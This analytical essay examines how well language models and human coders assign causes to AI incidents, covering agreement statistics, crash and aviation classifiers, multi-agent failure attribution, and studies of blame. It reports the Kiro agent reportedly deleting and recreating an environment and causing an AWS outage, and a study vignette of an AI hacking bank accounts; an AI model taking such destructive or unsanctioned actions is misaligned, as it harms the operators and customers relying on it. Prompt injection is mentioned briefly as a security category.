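The Initiative concluded from its pilot that cause was the least difficult of the five taxonomies. The causal score combines three labels for each incident, Entity, Intent and Timing, which the Initiative did not report separately, so the result does not show whether Entity was easy to classify. It would be surprising if it were, given how much trouble trained people have with main causes. The Initiative's summary of the pilot describes the causal taxonomy as covering the stage of the AI lifecycle and whether the harm was intentional, and does not mention Entity.

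Timing is very easy to label: 958 of the 988 incidents on the *MIT* page of the AI Incident Database are Post-deployment, as expected in a collection of failures that occurred in use. Suppose a model matched the consensus on all 10 Timing labels, 9 of 10 Intent labels and 5 of 10 Entity labels. Its causal score would be 24 out of 30, or 80%, although its Entity labels would be about as accurate as random guesses between Human and AI.

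A program could do nearly as well by giving every incident the most common labels, without reading anything. Across the 988 incidents, those labels are Post-deployment (97%), AI (71%) and Unintentional (57%). If the consensus labels followed the same proportions, the program would average 75%. The real figure for the pilot could be higher or lower, because the Initiative chose its 10 incidents for variety.

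Pooling raises the reviewers' agreement as well as the models' scores, so it can't fully explain why every model beat the baseline. The baseline is how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, while a model's score is how often it matched the consensus. The consensus should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's own labels, which may also help explain the models' higher scores.

Suppose a label has two possible values, and two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and always reach the right answer after discussion. Before discussion, they agree on 68% of incidents (both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%). A model that is right 70% of the time matches their consensus on 70% of incidents, so it beats the 68% human baseline even though it is less accurate than either reviewer.

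The sample is also too small to establish much about agreement on Entity. Even if a model had matched the consensus on 9 of the 10 Entity labels, its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. In a sample with the same proportions as the database, about three of the 10 incidents would be labeled Human, and there might be no joint failures.

### Larger tests on AI incidents

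Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that counts incidents of a chosen kind in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Mylius is a co-author, so the study is not fully independent of the MIT work. For a question about injuries and property damage from autonomous vehicles, the model decides whether an incident involved an autonomous vehicle and whether it caused that kind of harm. It can answer true, false or indeterminate. The San Antonio incident should fail the vehicle test, because the question covers only vehicles with more automation than BlueCruise.

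Three people labelled a sample of incidents for the vehicle question, and four labelled a sample for a question about AI chatbots. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was already old by then. The figures below are average kappas.

| Question | Decision | Between people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
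| Autonomous vehicles | Full match (both true) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| AI chatbots | Harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| AI chatbots | Full match (both true) | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did better than people on the full match for both questions, but on vehicles it was far worse than they were at deciding whether the harm matched. Its instructions, which were to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt, may partly explain this. That preference lowers agreement on the separate decisions but doesn't affect the full match, where both answers count as a no.

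Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it used one model, one run and very few raters. In one case, the model and a person agreed perfectly on the chatbot question, but the researchers suspect that labels leaked during rating. None of the decisions in the test was about what caused the harm.

A much larger test looked at what people and organisations did after an incident, such as filing lawsuits, apologising or withdrawing products. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract reports of these responses from thousands of news articles and then give each incident up to five labels from a list of 32. Two people independently labelled 300 of the incidents without seeing the model's answers.

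The model agreed more closely with each of the two people (kappa of 0.84 and 0.88) than they did with each other (0.76). The two people chose exactly the same set of labels for 27% of the incidents, while the model's set matched one person's for 48% and the other's for 55%. This is better evidence than the MIT pilot's because the sample is 30 times larger and the model is compared with individual people, not with a consensus. If all three had made their mistakes independently, the results would suggest the model made fewer than either person.

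The human labels may not have been independent, however. The coders labelled responses that GPT-5-mini had already extracted and worded, following the same prompt as the model and without reading the articles. Like the safety professionals in Ergai's HFACS study, they were sorting items that someone else had found. Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extraction by having another model compare 375 extracted statements with the articles, and it judged 87% of them faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim. Such omissions would be a serious fault when extracting causes, because "the family's lawyer says the car failed to brake" is a different claim from "the car failed to brake".

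Agreement also varied by label. For measures against conflicts of interest, kappa was only 0.17 between the two people and 0.21 between the model and one of them. The model's kappa was slightly higher than the human baseline, but still so low that its coding of this label was nearly useless.

The widest range of results comes from software security. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models vote on which of 20 security risks, if any, each of 6,639 incidents belonged to. A human reviewer judged 1,200 incidents, recording each answer before seeing the models' votes. Precision, the share of incidents given a label that belong under it, ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, to 13% for weaknesses in how AI systems store and search text as numbers.

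Precision was also low, at 31%, for incidents in which a system exposed its hidden instructions. Lambros and Wilson explain that attackers often expose these instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents involve both. Although the two categories have clearly distinct definitions, a classifier that must pick one has to rank two things that both happened. A coder choosing between Human and AI in the San Antonio case has much the same problem.

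All of these precision checks used entries from technical vulnerability databases, not the news reports in the collection, which are closer to what the AI Incident Database contains.

The classifier also seems to have been bad at identifying incidents that fit none of the 20 risks. These made up about 38% of the human-checked set. According to Lambros and Wilson, the classifier behind their ranking identified none of them, while one of the models they tested separately identified 49%. They also report that the three models' consensus put 2,394 incidents outside the taxonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the classifier identifying none. If the MIT classifier similarly tends not to reject the main options, that might help explain why it so rarely chooses Other.

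### Accident and crash reports

Researchers gave accident reports to language models well before they tried AI incidents at scale, but the early results are now mostly of historical interest. In one test, ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4 correctly answered 70–96% of simple questions about 100 crash narratives from Iowa and Kansas, but had trouble with multi-step causal questions. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2024) found that carefully designed prompts could improve the classification of AI incidents.

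In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) used language models to apply HFACS codes to NTSB reports on accidents in general aviation, which is mostly private flying. They used only the two lower tiers, unsafe acts and their preconditions, because private flights rarely involve organisational factors. For the San Antonio crash, this would leave out Ford's design decisions. A model read each accident narrative and chose all the codes that applied from a list of ten.

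Researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct codes and penalising invented ones.

| Model | All codes exactly right | At least one code right | Average F1 across categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 4% | 74% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 18% | 88% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7% | 88% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 83% | 0.37 |

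F1 combines precision with sensitivity (also called recall), the share of a code's true cases that the classifier finds. The last column averages F1 across codes, giving rare codes as much weight as common ones. The trained model had become better at the common codes than at the rare ones, so its average was lower than GPT-5-mini's, even though it got the complete answer right more than twice as often.

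Exact matching is a harsh measure when an incident can have several labels, so the 18% match rate is less bad than it looks. The two people in the study of incident responses matched exactly only 27% of the time, on what was probably an easier task. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that human experts can manage the task, but they did not test any, and the human studies of HFACS give little reason for such confidence. It is more worrying that only about half of the codes the trained model assigned were correct.

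Police crash reports provide the closest thing to a test on joint failures. In Michigan, an officer records the hazardous action that contributed most to a crash, such as speeding or failing to yield. In *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to predict this label for two-vehicle crashes. They added a category for crashes in which both drivers did something hazardous. The model's overall accuracy was 80% on 87,347 test cases.

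| Officers' label | Test cases | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and stopping violations | 35,118 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Right-of-way and traffic control violations | 32,273 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Lane and direction violations | 8,426 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Manoeuvring and signalling errors | 5,355 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Careless or reckless driving | 2,515 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| No hazardous action | 2,120 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
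| Both drivers took hazardous actions | 1,540 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

The model found only about 2% of the crashes in which both drivers were at fault, or roughly 30 out of 1,540. A table of its labels would make shared fault look almost non-existent. These misses barely lower the overall accuracy because such crashes are less than 2% of the test cases.

Both drivers in these crashes were human, so the result may not generalise to crashes involving a person and a machine. Training a model this small on such lopsided data also makes it unlikely to choose the rare labels, and a large prompted model would not have acquired that bias from the Michigan records. Four older kinds of classifier did almost as badly on the "both" category, with sensitivities from 0 to 0.08, so the problem may lie in the inputs. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the narratives from the boxes on the police form and left out alcohol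 because so few records mentioned it. A narrative of the San Antonio crash built this way would have omitted that the Honda's driver was drunk.

The model's probabilities contained more information than its labels. When Chen and colleagues edited the test cases so that both drivers were distracted, the typical probability of "both" rose by 57%, but it had started so low that the rise may have changed few labels. The MIT pilot suggests that in future work a model could score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one, which would preserve this kind of information.

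Models can also put too much weight on a vivid detail. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes an explosion on a vessel with an intoxicated crew. Working from the report alone, a model concluded that alcohol vapour had ignited. When the researchers also gave it records of similar accidents, it correctly identified propane gas. This is one of two examples chosen for the paper, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. A drunk driver in a stationary car could mislead a model in the same way.

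### Why the human baseline can be a low bar

The two reviewers in the MIT pilot had a weighted kappa of only 0.31 on harm severity, which set a low baseline for the models. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that beat it most decisively, but its answers also changed most often when it was run again. The models did worst on the EU AI Act risk level, where the baseline was much higher, at 0.56. The MIT AI Risk Initiative thinks this partly explains their poor results there. How easily models beat the baseline on a taxonomy therefore depends partly on how much the reviewers disagreed.

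The pilot measured agreement on cause by exact matches, which can be especially misleading. In the earlier example of two coders and 100 incidents, a program that labelled every incident AI would score exactly at the human baseline without ever identifying a person as the cause. Its kappa would be 0, showing no agreement beyond chance, but the pilot did not report kappa for cause.

Even with kappa, equal scores can mean that people and models are equally unreliable. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* compared coding by models and human analysts with that of an expert panel. Both groups agreed with the panel on about 93% of the coding decisions, with an average kappa of 0.34. As in O'Connor's study of aviators, much of the raw agreement was that a code did not apply. The models matched the humans, but a kappa of 0.34 is poor support for counting how often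 any one code occurs.

The human baseline could be even lower for joint failures. Suppose coders must choose between Human and AI for crashes like San Antonio, and they split evenly because the evidence supports both answers. Any two coders would then agree half the time. A classifier that chose at random, without reading the incident report, would agree with a coder just as often, so it could match the human baseline on those incidents.

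## How much does the available evidence limit the label?

Two coders who disagree about San Antonio can both consult a long official report, but a classifier usually has much less evidence. The model behind the OECD monitor writes each entry from three news articles, and the AI Incident Database also relies heavily on press reports. A reporter can describe the wreck and quote the police, but can rarely say what the car detected or where the driver was looking, because that information is stored in recorders that outsiders struggle to read.

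In San Antonio, the police could read the airbag module themselves, but it stored nothing about BlueCruise. The NTSB needed Ford's help with the other recorders, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitor. Without that help, investigators could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on. A reporter writing that week could at best have relied on the driver's statement to a police officer at the scene that it was on.

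### The records behind the San Antonio verdict

Some of the evidence came from modules in the car and some from telematics, the data that the car sends wirelessly to Ford.

| Record | What it showed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, and no braking or evasive steering in the last 5 seconds. Emergency braking was on but never activated | Whether BlueCruise was on |
| Driver-monitor module | Where the driver looked in the last 5 seconds, the software's verdict that he was attentive, and one photograph | Anything earlier |
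| Telematics on driver alerts | Changes of driving mode and the two alerts, up to 6 seconds before impact | What he was looking at when he looked away |
| Telematics on driving | About 10 minutes of speeds and driving modes | The last 5 minutes 30 seconds |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash | What each sensor detected, how confidently, and images of the road |

The NTSB learned of the two alerts partly by luck, because Ford collects that type of data from a limited number of randomly selected cars, including this one. The driver did not recall any alerts, and the car's module had data going back only five seconds. The NTSB cited the alerts as evidence of overreliance. Without them, its case for that part of the probable cause would have been weaker.

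A single record can also mislead. The gaze data show that the driver's eyes were on the console two seconds before impact, so he was probably looking down, and the investigators found no evidence of fatigue. In the photograph taken at that moment, his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, so someone who had only this picture might conclude that he was falling asleep.

The report also gives two totals for his forward glances. The factual part gives 0.4 seconds, but the analysis lists glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, which add up to 1 second. The factual part probably gives the longest single glance as the total by mistake. A classifier that read only that part would repeat the error.

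The gap left by the BlueCruise module matters more, because it affects whether Ford's design decision was a cause at all. If the sensors never registered the Honda, the cruise control would not have slowed for it even without the rule against slowing for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. If they did register it, the rule may have been a but-for cause of the death.

The same module worked in the Philadelphia crash, and its readings are the kind of evidence missing for San Antonio. Between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before the Philadelphia impact, it registered no vehicle ahead, although a camera image from one second before shows a car about 100 feet away. At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle at 49 feet, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5. A coder could mark this as a known detection failure, but the same label for San Antonio is only a reasonable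 guess.

The evidence about the driver also has gaps. He had a second phone, and Google, which owns the internet calling service it used, had not supplied the records despite several subpoenas. The gaze data rule out much phone use in the last five seconds, but the earlier alerts show only that he was looking away from the road. Witness evidence did not make up for these gaps. The woman who changed lanes in time recalled no lights on the Honda, but a stretched bulb filament showed that a brake or parking light was on when the Ford hit it. A news report based on her account would have described an unlit car and made the Ford's driver look less careless.

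US rules do little to close these gaps. They require a car's event recorder to store data such as speed and braking, but not whether partial automation was on. A 2024 amendment lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but didn't add automation status, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to propose adding it. Twenty seconds of steady speed would show that nobody braked, but not whether the driver was supervising an automated system. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

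### Crashes that never reach the federal database

Carmakers must report a crash to NHTSA if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met certain criteria, such as causing a death or setting off an airbag. The NTSB concluded that the resulting database likely misses some of these crashes and some of the factors behind them.

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Carmakers learned of about 74% of all the reported incidents through telematics alerts, and 95% of those alerts came from Teslas. The other carmakers combined learned of only about a quarter of their reported incidents this way. This probably helps explain why Tesla has reported so many more crashes than Ford.

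Unreported crashes may differ from reported ones. Of the 24 Ford reports with a known source, 16 came from the driver or the driver's representative. A driver who was looking at a phone has less reason to contact the manufacturer, so the database could underrepresent the crashes in which the driver's lapse was clearest. This is speculation, but a classifier that reads only the reports cannot check it.

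Reports that do arrive can be incomplete for the same reason as the San Antonio records. If a report doesn't mention distraction, the driver may have been attentive, or the car may not have recorded where he was looking. A classifier that assumes the driver was attentive in both cases will label some joint failures as failures of the machine alone.

### What if every step is on record?

Researchers can use AI agents to test whether better records would solve the problem. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Several agents with different roles can share a task, and a log records their messages and actions.

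*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced automated failure attribution, in which a program reads the log of a failed task and identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

This is the but-for test with a tie-break. The tie-break always gives one answer, but which one depends on where the log begins. A log of the half minute before the San Antonio crash would start with the driver looking away, so he would be the cause. If the log went back to the design of the cruise control, the cause might be Ford.

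Taken literally, the definition also assumes that once a step is corrected, all the later steps go right. Correcting even a trivial early slip would then produce a success, so the first slip would always be decisive. In practice, the experts who labelled the logs looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues admit that this judgement can be subjective.

The Who&When benchmark contains logs of 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, and they discussed those until they agreed. Even these logs did not always contain enough evidence. The experts had to visit a website to find out whether an agent had missed a fact there or the site never had it.

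The best scores in that first study were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. By November 2026, the method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) had reached about 47% for the step, using a model called GLM-5.3-Flash. The method starts from the final result and traces it back through the points where one agent handed work to another or where the same content reappears. The model then reads the connected steps together. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method found the exact step in 46.2% of the logs and the responsible agent in 69.6%. The same model found the step in 28.3% when it was simply given the whole log.

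Part of the improvement comes from an easier test. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task, while the scores in the first study are averages of runs with and without the answer.

Longer logs provide more evidence but can still make the decisive step harder to find. With Sonnet 5.5, the new method found that step in 52% of logs in a set averaging about 9 steps, and in 33% in a set averaging about 52. On LongRCA, a newer benchmark whose 1,140 logs average 156 steps, the best score was 23.6%, although the models there were not given the correct answers to the tasks.

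### More than one defensible answer

The scores may be low partly because the benchmark accepts only one step as correct. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently judge every step of 289 logs. For each step they faulted, the experts gave a reason and said what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which step was the failing one in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks starting with code was fine.

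The new benchmark keeps these differences. It ranks each step by the share of experts who faulted it, so a step that all three faulted ranks above a step that only one did. A cause label could work the same way. For San Antonio, the database would then show how many coders chose Human and how many chose AI, instead of presenting the most common choice as fact.

When In and colleagues asked a model about the same log several times, its answers covered several of the experts' views. They conclude that models scored low in earlier tests because the benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because the models were limited. Their data show that the benchmarks understate what models can do, but the conclusion goes too far. A model is more likely to match an accepted answer when it gets several tries and there are several accepted answers, and models also make many mistakes when there is only one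 right answer.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, created such a test by planting the faults, so the correct answers were known. Six AI agents each handled one link of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five links, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Another model, the auditor, then had to identify where the fault had entered. Working from the raw documentation, it was right about 64% of the time.

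### Reports that come with a conclusion

The auditor did much worse when it read the agents' own reports instead of the raw documentation. These reports could include a line naming the suspected origin of the fault. With agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor's accuracy fell to 26%. When no agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases from the reports, compared with 60.3% from the raw documentation.

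Arslan then deleted only the line about the suspected origin from the reports. Accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in cases where the line was wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where it was right. By these figures, deleting the line helps overall if it is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Wrong lines also affected more capable auditors. Deleting them raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

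News articles also mix observations, such as that the car did not brake, with conclusions, such as a police officer's opinion that the driver was careless. The MIT tool, as Mylius described it in 2025, assigned cause labels based on text that included both. It could instead extract the observations first and base the label on those, much as it already did for severity. But removing every conclusion would be a mistake, because an NTSB finding after a two-year investigation is much more likely to be right than a remark at the roadside.

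Accuracy also varied widely with where the fault entered the chain. With the suspected origin deleted, the auditor found 21.9% of faults at the first link and 8.8% at the second, but 42.2%, 52.8% and 73.5% at the third, fourth and fifth. These figures cover only the GPT-4.1 Mini runs in which no agent named the true origin. Arslan did not set out to test position and does not claim that it explains the pattern. Evidence of later faults may be easier to find because it is more recent in the record. If the same is true of accident reports, a classifier would detect the driver's last glances more easily than a decision Ford made years earlier.

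### Evidence that a model does not use

A model may also process the relevant evidence and still give the wrong answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven small open models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the faulty step from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads the log. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompt identified the faulty step in 14.3% of the shorter Who&When logs, and the probe identified it in 47.6%. The probe's result is close to the 50.8% that much larger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached with prompting.

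The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples that the prompted models never saw. Some of its advantage may come from learning what kind of step the experts tended to mark. Zheng and colleagues therefore also altered the models as they ran, strengthening the connection between the parts that attend to the faulty step and the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's score on the shorter logs to 30.2%, so at least some of the information was usable, but its score on the longer logs reached only 10.7%.

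The study probed only models with at most 7 billion parameters, not the larger ones that might label incidents. If the result holds for those larger models, some wrong cause labels will come from how a model turns evidence into an answer, and longer reports or better crash recorders would not correct those errors.

### When one of the parties is a person

In all these tests, only AI agents can be at fault. The log records most of the information an agent had, because its instructions, inputs and messages are largely text. It records much less about a person. A chat log contains what a user typed, but not whether the user read the warning above the text box. The gaze data from the Ford show where the driver looked, but not what he noticed, so the NTSB had to infer overreliance from his glances, the alerts, and evidence that he understood BlueCruise.

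The tie-break that chooses the earliest decisive error would also work against users, since a conversation usually starts with the user's request. Suppose the request is ambiguous and the agent guesses its meaning instead of asking. Either a clearer request or a question from the agent would have prevented the failure, so both errors are decisive. The user's error came first, so the user gets the blame. This seems wrong for an assistant that is supposed to check what people want.

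Researchers could help to settle such cases by correcting one step by an AI agent and running the system again from there. The Who&When experts instead judged the logs by reading them, and Luo and colleagues leave such reruns to future work. If a language model plays the user, researchers can also correct the user's step and compare the results. This should work well for misunderstandings but less well for overreliance, unless the simulated user loses concentration as a real person does when little is happening.

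### Which errors would better records remove?

Better records would help most where a coder cannot tell whether something happened. Without the gaze data, the San Antonio crash looks much like one in which an attentive driver had no time to react. Without the sensor data, nobody can say whether Ford's 65 mph rule made a difference. The correct label in these cases is "unknown", but a classifier can use it only if the taxonomy includes it.

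The classifier in *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) checks each possible type of error against the whole log and decides whether the log supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. It then names the responsible agent or agents only for the supported errors. An incident classifier could check in the same way whether the driver was inattentive and, separately, whether the system failed to detect an obstacle. Its instructions would have to encourage the unsettled answer, though. Arslan's agents could leave the suspected origin blank, but did so in at most 0.3% of the alarms they raised.

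Even with a complete record, a model could overlook a step in a long log or adopt someone else's wrong conclusion. The record also would not settle which of two real failures was the main one. If the BlueCruise module had worked and Google had handed over the phone records, coders would know whether the car had detected the Honda and might know whether the driver had used his second phone. But choosing between Human and AI would be no easier, because the driver was not watching the road and the car did not brake.

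## Do the labels lean toward the human or the machine?

A coder who has to choose between the driver and the car, with good evidence for both, might as well toss a coin. If every coder did this, about half of joint failures would be labeled Human and half AI, and the arbitrary choices would roughly cancel out in a large total. A lean, which is a tendency to choose the same side whenever the evidence is balanced, does not cancel out however many incidents there are.

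Agreement scores do not reveal whether labels lean toward the human or the machine, because two coders who always choose Human agree on every joint failure. A language model that also always chose Human would score perfectly against their labels.

Any lean in the labels could come from people's own judgments, since models learn from human writing and researchers score them against human labels. It could also come from reports that favour one side, or from the model itself.

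### How people divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver drove, while the second driver monitored and could step in. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver didn't step in, so both made mistakes. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, using 100-point scales.

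When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both had made mistakes, participants rated the person's blame about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies. The gap came mainly from lower ratings for the machine. As the main driver, the machine scored 57 when a person was supposed to be monitoring it and 68 when a second machine was, although it behaved identically in both stories. In San Antonio, too, a machine was driving and a person was supposed to be watching.

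The gap was smaller in later studies. It was 10.7 points out of 100 when 375 people read stories that looked like newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points when Awad and colleagues repeated that study with 2,000 people representative of the US population. The gap was in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups. A label that names only the main cause could exaggerate such a small gap, because a coder who would rate the driver 68 and the car 66 has to choose Human.

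Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, seem to have found the opposite. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones for the same mistakes, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. But each car had only one driver. Both findings can be true if people judge a machine more harshly than a person when it drives alone, and less harshly when a person alongside it also failed. The earlier experiments support this, since a fully automated car scored 75.6 for its mistake and a car with a person monitoring it scored 59.5.

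Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this. Their participants expected the machines to make more mistakes than people, so disappointment does not seem to explain the harsher ratings.

People also shift responsibility towards the human in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, about a two-member bank team that mishandled loan applications. The stories did not indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the study that tested an explanation, a belief that the AI had less autonomy accounted for just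 under half of the effect.

People can see an AI system as a bigger cause of harm than its user when the system itself chooses the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the system's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. In a later experiment where the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the system and 82 for the user.

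Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. This allowed four comparisons between a person and an AI system in the same role, and the person got the higher causal rating in each, by 13 to 26 points. Some of that difference could come from the samples, because the researchers recruited the two sets of participants separately. The stories are also about deliberate crimes, which are quite unlike a moment's inattention on a motorway.

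The number of parties in the story also affected the ratings. When the story included a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the user as less of a cause but the AI system about the same. When it described the system as a language model and a separate tool that carried out the model's plans, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. Unlike Shapley shares, these ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

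### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. According to EPIC's summary, this can happen by accident or on purpose. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives the examples of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash.

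The most direct test is by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a partially automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The driver was paying attention, distracted for a few seconds, or distracted for longer. Distracted drivers were either using the car's screen or daydreaming.

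Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take over, but did not hold them less responsible. They held daydreaming drivers about as responsible as drivers who had chosen to look at the screen. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower.

A crumple zone requires that the driver had little control, so a high rating for the driver is not enough to show one. In the San Antonio crash, an attentive driver would have had time to react. Watching the road was also the driver's job, and people normally consider such duties when they choose a main cause, so Human is a defensible label. The term "crumple zone" fits better if an account blames the driver for losing concentration but leaves out the monitor that was supposed to catch the lapse.

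The evidence on whether people blame the operator is also mixed. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) mentions two studies. In one, people assigned some responsibility even to the occupants of fully automated cars, who could not have intervened. In the other, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash if an autonomous vehicle caused it than if a human driver did.

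The options on a form can also push blame towards people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each juror divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

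Three jurors began with the same division of fault in one case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One moved the whole 15% to the company, which had deployed the system. Another raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%. The victim or the user received more fault in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system. Some of those increases would occur if everyone's share grew in proportion, but in 27% of the responses the victim or the user gained more than that.

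Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that just answered twice, so a few of these jurors may simply have changed their minds. The experiment is still relevant to incident labels because the Entity field has no separate value for a company, so a reader may think a Human label meant for Ford refers to the driver.

### The Kiro outage

Reports of the same event can present different parties as the cause. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer went down for 13 hours in one of the two mainland Chinese regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Customers use the service to see what they are spending. Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses and sells, was involved.

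The Financial Times broke the story. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, citing the same report, says that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, also describes an earlier outage that, according to three employees, involved an older AI assistant, Amazon Q Developer.

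Amazon replied in a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

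The company's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that there was a second incident.

The OECD monitor's entry on the case, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*, was written by a language model. It classifies the event as an AI incident because of "the AI system's malfunction directly causing operational harm". The summary mentions Amazon's explanation but treats the tool's autonomous actions as central. It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although Amazon said the engineer's permissions were too broad. The entry classifies the loss of a spending dashboard as harm to critical infrastructure, which seems a stretch.

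If the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did, this was a joint failure, because the outage required both the agent's decision to delete the environment and the excessive permissions that let it do so. Amazon does not deny in its post that Kiro made the change. It argues that any tool could have done the same, but that argument is about other possible outages. As Gizmodo objected, a person could have made this mistake, but an AI agent did.

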